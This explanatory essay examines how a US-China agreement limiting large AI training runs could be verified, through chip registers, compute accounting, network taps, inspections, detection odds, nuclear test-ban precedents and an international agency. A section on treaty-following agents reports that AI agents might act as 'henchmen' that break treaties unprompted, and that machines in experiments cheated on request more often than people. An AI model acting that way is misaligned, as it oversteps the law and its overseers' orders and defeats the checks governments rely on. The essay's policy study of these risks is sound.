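For these reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Developers may also learn to spread one training run across many buildings, none of which would look large enough to matter.

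Once monitors know where the chips are, they have to find out how they are being used. One method, called *compute accounting*, resembles the way nuclear inspectors account for a plant's nuclear material. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month, and an illegal training run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 6.9 million. If monitors can confirm how the site used 90% of its time, the remaining 720,000 chip-hours are only about a tenth of what the run needs. But ten such sites would have enough unexplained time between them for a complete run every month, if their owner could link them.

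Monitors could check the records by repeating a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. If a tenth of the entries are false, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one false entry. If only one in a hundred is false, the chance falls to 18%. Compute accounting therefore suits rules about very large runs, which a developer cannot hide in a few small entries.

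Governments could also make illegal training runs impractical. Training a model requires chips to exchange much more data than answering questions with a finished one. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. Inspectors could check the cables without reading anyone's code. Like the rule that made tanker owners install separate ballast tanks, this would regulate visible equipment instead of conduct that inspectors mostly cannot see.

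### How the secretariat would pursue a suspicion

Suppose factory records show that a cloud company received 12,000 chips, but its registered sites hold only 8,000. The secretariat would first ask the company's government for an explanation. The company may have resold or scrapped the other 4,000, which paperwork or a visit to the buyer could confirm.

If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the secretariat would request managed access, modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors could count chips, check serial numbers, compare electricity bills with the declared work and interview staff. Operators can delete records much faster than they can move 4,000 chips, so cameras and meters would have to be in place before any dispute began.

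The secretariat would then report to the two governments. Daley wants a rapid challenge procedure and escalating penalties, starting with extra inspections or the loss of access to the other country's market. Without agreed penalties, the governments would have to negotiate over each breach while the training continued.

### Which checks are ready

No country has an independent check of this kind today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examines laws that use compute thresholds, including the European Union's AI Act, and finds no independent technical way to confirm that developers report their training compute accurately or disclose every run. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, warns that developers' reports do not replace outside oversight.

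*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four parts. Monitors must confirm that developers have described their declared work truthfully, that this work meets the rules, that chips at known sites did nothing else, and that no hidden sites exist. A careful cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected. If monitors would notice 90% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden sites, such a cheat has a 30% chance of being caught.

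Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected logs of their own activity | Some features exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research and new equipment |
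| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors show how hard the chips worked, and trusted computers repeat samples of the work | Needs research and separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and other sources | In use already, but outsiders cannot easily check the findings |

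If each layer had an independent 30% chance of exposing a violation, all six together would have an 88% chance, and the three that rely on people would have a 66% chance. The second figure is probably too high, because a small, loyal team working in isolation could defeat all three.

The technical layers have advanced since 2025. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to record all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, even if neither side trusts the other's processors. Monitors would still have to compare these records with the declared work. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo says it is building tools to support such checks. The company wants governments and AI developers to tell it which claims they most need to verify, because some of the tools fit only one kind of rule.

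Researchers in China and the West have begun to work on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. In the reference case, oversight could include inspectors and auditors, proof could include cryptographic evidence about a training run, and infrastructure could include monitoring devices in data centres. Shih and colleagues caution that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry.

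### How much access to demand

The main designs differ in how far they rely on new technology to protect secrets.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not yet verify rules about the computations in data centres but could do so after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, better algorithms will greatly reduce the compute needed, and armies and spies will use the same technology for secret work. They propose that data centres install simple devices built only for verification, and that both sides inspect and secure a shared data centre that could analyse confidential information without revealing it.

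They are less hopeful about rules on AI-enabled weapons. They expect only limited verification even after five years' work, because the weapons move around and armies will not want anyone to examine them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks that building superhuman AI under present conditions would probably kill everyone. According to its *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, inspectors could start monitoring almost immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Most of the technical methods in the report still needed years of research when it appeared, but Scher and Thiergart argue that governments can often make up for missing technology by granting more access.

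The two judgements are compatible because they assume different levels of fear. The Oxford team asks what governments would accept if they insisted on keeping their secrets, while MIRI asks what they could do if they were frightened enough to give up that secrecy. In the reference case, the two countries want only a warning, so they are unlikely to be that frightened.

MIRI has also drafted a much stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train. The ban could last for decades, until researchers had learned to build superhuman AI safely.

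The draft treaty also forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but only 18 days to perform 10²². The rule would therefore do much more to prevent large secret runs than medium-sized ones. It would also bring many university departments and small companies under inspection, since 16 chips cost only about $500,000 in 2025.

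Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They believe the danger of superhuman AI justifies accepting these downsides. Someone who rates that danger much lower would have little reason to accept their treaty, but might still want the warning that Daley's version provides.

### Catching a run before it ends

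An agreement meant to give warning fails if monitors discover a training run only after the model exists, because the developer can copy the finished model and hide the copies. Suppose monitors check for undeclared runs at the end of each month, and each check has an independent 50% chance of detecting one. A three-month run has a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of escaping all three checks, so monitors catch it before completion 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a one-month run.

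Governments also need time to respond. If they take a month to agree on what to do, monitors must detect the three-month run by the second check, and the chance of catching it in time falls to 75%. Governments would have no chance of stopping the one-month run. More frequent checks would help in both cases. Weekly checks that each had only a 16% chance of detecting a run would have about a 50% chance over four weeks, and could give governments up to three weeks' notice of a one-month run.

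A cheat might prefer a slower run at a smaller site. About 3,300 chips could do in three months what 10,000 do in one. If the smaller site is harder to notice, so that each monthly check has only a 20% chance of finding it, monitors would catch the run 49% of the time, about as often as the faster one. A longer run is therefore easier to catch only if the extra checks outweigh the difficulty of noticing a smaller site.

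The checks may not be independent either. If half of the possible hiding places are invisible to the monitors and the other half are obvious, the first check has a 50% chance of finding a hidden site and later checks add nothing. Using different kinds of evidence would help more than repeating the same satellite pass, since a site that looks like a warehouse from above may still have an unusual electricity bill or an engineer who reveals what it does.

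By the deterrence condition given earlier, a 50% chance of discovery deters a state that would lose at least as much from exposure as it would gain from success. An 87.5% chance deters a state even if its loss would be only a seventh of its gain. If a government believed that one secret run would give it a decisive advantage, even 87.5% might not be enough.

### Keeping secrets during an inspection

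To confirm that a training run stayed below the threshold, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how it connects them, how heavily it uses them and what program it runs on them. From the answers, they could also learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power for an emergency, which sites do military work and how a leading laboratory trains its models. The transparency–security trade-off applies here too, and it is worse because laboratories also have commercial secrets to protect.

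Lawfare describes cryptographic techniques that offer a partial answer. They let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct, while revealing only the result. In the reference case, a laboratory could store a *hash* of its training records each day, which is a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Monitors could later pick some days at random. The shared data centre would check that those days' records still matched their hashes, repeat part of the training, and report only whether the laboratory had told the truth.

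Even such brief answers could, over time, reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images and job advertisements. The other government could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI. Daley fears a loop in which better analysis makes states more nervous about sharing data, so they have more doubts about each other and demand more access.

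Daley's remedy is *filterability*, which means that the inspection system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information and let the inspected country check what monitors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole inspection system could limit them against a hostile state. For now, governments would have to choose between cruder checks that reveal little, such as counting chips, and closer checks that risk revealing more.

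### When less compute is enough

Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations in one month takes 10,000 chips today. At that rate, training an equally capable model in the same time would take about 3,300 chips a year from now, 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. The training site could be too small for satellites to recognise within two years, and could nearly fit in a shipping container after about four.

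Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Developers have also learned to improve a model's answers by running it for longer on each question, which a limit on training does not cover.

Governments could lower the threshold every year, but they would then have to inspect many more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that between about 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 MW. Scher and colleagues would slow the threshold's decline by restricting research into better algorithms. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But checking what scientists think about is far more intrusive than counting chips, and a researcher can test some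 ideas on a few machines.

Daley replies, more modestly, that a large training run is a useful warning sign even if it measures ability imperfectly. For the next few years the most capable models will probably still come from very large runs, so a country that declared all its very large runs would reveal something important. The same reasoning could not support a permanent ban, which would have to stop every dangerous run, including those after the next few years.

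### A leader with no reason to join

Daley's agreement assumes that both countries value a warning more than the chance to surprise the other. A country that expects a lasting advantage may not. Suppose the leader in AI gains 10 from receiving warnings if the race stays close. If its lead would otherwise become permanent, however, declaring its runs would alert its rival in time to catch up, and this would cost it 40. If q is the probability of a permanent lead, joining pays only when

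10(1 − q) > 40q, that is, when q < 0.2.

If the leading country thinks it has more than a one-in-five chance of a permanent lead, it does better to stay out of the agreement, even if monitors can catch every violation and keep every secret. The country that is behind has an incentive to join, so its eagerness to sign is weak evidence of good faith.

The leader may be wrong about its prospects. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Theft or one clever idea could erase a lead that short. But if AI begins to improve itself quickly, six months might be decisive, and the leader will know its own progress better than outsiders.

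A shared danger would change the leader's calculation more. Winning the race is worth less to a leader that believes an uncontrolled AI could harm everyone, including its makers. Even then, it would want to know that its rival was also holding back. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* quotes Vice President JD Vance as saying he did not know whether the United States would pause dangerous AI development, partly because China might not. Monitoring could remove that doubt about China, but it could not persuade a government to accept a limit if that government expects to win and does not fear the AI it would build.

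### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year. The Americans, who had once asked for twenty, wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left underground tests legal.

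Science alone could not settle whether there should be three or seven inspections a year, because the right number also depended on how much each side thought the other wanted to cheat and how much spying the Soviet Union would tolerate. Suppose there were 20 unexplained tremors a year, one of which was a secret test, and that inspectors picked sites at random and always recognised an explosion. Three inspections would find the test 15% of the time and seven would find it 35% of the time. Three would deter a government that stood to lose six times as much if caught as it would gain if undetected. If the loss were only twice the gain, seven would deter it but three would not.

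Opponents of a ban could also point out that a state might hide a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which weakens the tremor. But nobody knew how often a state could dig such a cavity, contain the explosion and keep the work secret. Opponents assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of being caught.

A compute threshold would raise the same kind of dispute. Governments would have to decide what size of undeclared training run monitors must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Opponents of the agreement could always describe another way to cheat and demand another inspection. Some of these warnings would identify real flaws, but others would be attempts to block the agreement.

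Seismologists later made the dispute over nuclear tests more manageable. In 1976 governments at the disarmament talks in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which included specialists from both sides of the Cold War. Over two decades the group designed a worldwide monitoring network and tested it in three large trials. In 1986 an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences also placed American seismographs near the main Soviet test site, while the two governments were still arguing about verification.

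Better instruments could reduce the number of inspections needed. In the example above, if seismologists could explain all but eight of the tremors, three inspections would have a 37.5% chance of finding the secret test, slightly higher than the chance with seven inspections before. When governments negotiated a complete test ban in the 1990s, they could start from a monitoring system that experts from many countries had already tried. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, and its monitoring network later detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

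In 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty, and several senators argued that a state could still hide small tests. The treaty has never taken effect because several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so.

Daley recommends similar joint work on AI, but in short cycles, because the field changes too fast for a twenty-year programme. AI laboratories, chip makers, security experts and independent scientists would test what each method can detect, how much confidential information it leaks and how soon it gives warning. Both sides would agree in advance on the kinds of cheating to test, and other teams would repeat the work. A panel trusted by both sides could review the most sensitive results and publish only its conclusions. Such tests would make it harder for opponents to invent a new technical objection whenever the two sides came close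 to agreement, though governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), which draws lessons for AI from three types of nuclear agreement, recommends starting with an incomplete system that has the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. In the reference case, the two countries could start by registering chips and declaring training runs, then add closer checks as they became ready.

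### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

A government could also try to build its promise into the AI systems that work for it. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes AI agents that obey their government's instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. Agents here are systems that can carry out long tasks without detailed supervision. Such agents would refuse to prepare an undeclared training run above the threshold, even if officials told them to.

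A treaty-following agent is a way of tying hands that is supposed to prevent a breach rather than penalise it afterwards. According to the article, states would need fewer intrusive inspections if such an agent worked.

The proposal also addresses the risk that ordinary AI agents will act as "henchmen", the article's term for agents that are loyal to a government but indifferent to law. Such an agent might break a treaty without being asked because it judged that this would help. Other countries could not easily tell whether anyone had ordered the violation, so even an honest government would struggle to prove its good faith. AI agents also have less reason than human officials to refuse illegal orders, leak to the press or worry about prosecution, and the article cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat more often than people did.

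Replacing staff with AI agents would therefore weaken whistleblower programmes and interviews, the verification layers that Baker and colleagues regard as most readily available. Agents that followed the treaty might make up for some of that loss, particularly in a laboratory where agents did most of the work and a secret training run would be hard to organise without them.

Other governments would still need to know that the agents in use were the treaty-following ones and that no others were running elsewhere. A state controls its own models and could retrain them. MIRI warns that no current defence can stop a determined attacker with full access to a model from removing its restrictions. Scher and Thiergart thought that developers could probably make the AI of 2024 follow such principles after a few years of research, but that this might be extremely difficult with much more capable systems.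 Two countries' agents might also interpret vague treaty language differently. The article suggests that they could apply the existing international rules for interpreting treaties, or defer to a special tribunal.

In the reference case, treaty-following agents would be useful alongside monitoring but a poor replacement for it. They would make cheating harder for a government that relied on them, but would do nothing to stop a government that kept a second set of agents to cheat with.

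### What an international agency could add

The United States and China could run Daley's secretariat by themselves, as Washington and Moscow ran the inspections under the INF Treaty. But a two-country agreement would not cover much of what they need to watch, including chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea, equipment makers in the Netherlands and data centres around the world. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods into those that need little help from the suspected country, those that need its permission and those that depend on rules for advanced hardware. An international agency could be most useful for the last group, because it could keep one register of chips and inspect factories under the same rules everywhere.

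An agency could also run the shared data centre. Both countries would have to examine its equipment closely, and each might find a neutral site easier to accept than one on its rival's territory. The agency could investigate tips from intelligence services without exposing the source, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. Because it would have its own independent staff, which New START lacked, it could keep working if the two governments stopped talking.

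The case for a bilateral arrangement is strongest where secrets are most valuable. Knowledge of how to train an advanced model is easy to copy, and a multinational staff could spread it to countries that lack it. Governments could have the agency keep the chip register and inspect factories and buildings, and leave any close examination of training itself to automated checks or small teams from the two countries.

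Like the nuclear agency, an AI agency would probably have to leave enforcement to governments, since neither the United States nor China is likely to let an international body punish it. Scher and colleagues would have the two countries run their proposed treaty through an executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. This would reflect who has the most advanced AI, but either country could block a finding against itself unless the rules required inspectors to publish their findings.

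The two governments are still some way from creating any of this. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says many Chinese ministries and agencies have a stake in AI, but none has clear authority to assess the risks of the most advanced models. It says the process will take at least one to two years and produce several linked arrangements, such as technical channels between experts and political oversight by diplomats, rather than a single arms control treaty. Until Beijing gives a body that authority, American experts who want to run a joint test of a monitoring method will not know which Chinese office can agree to it.
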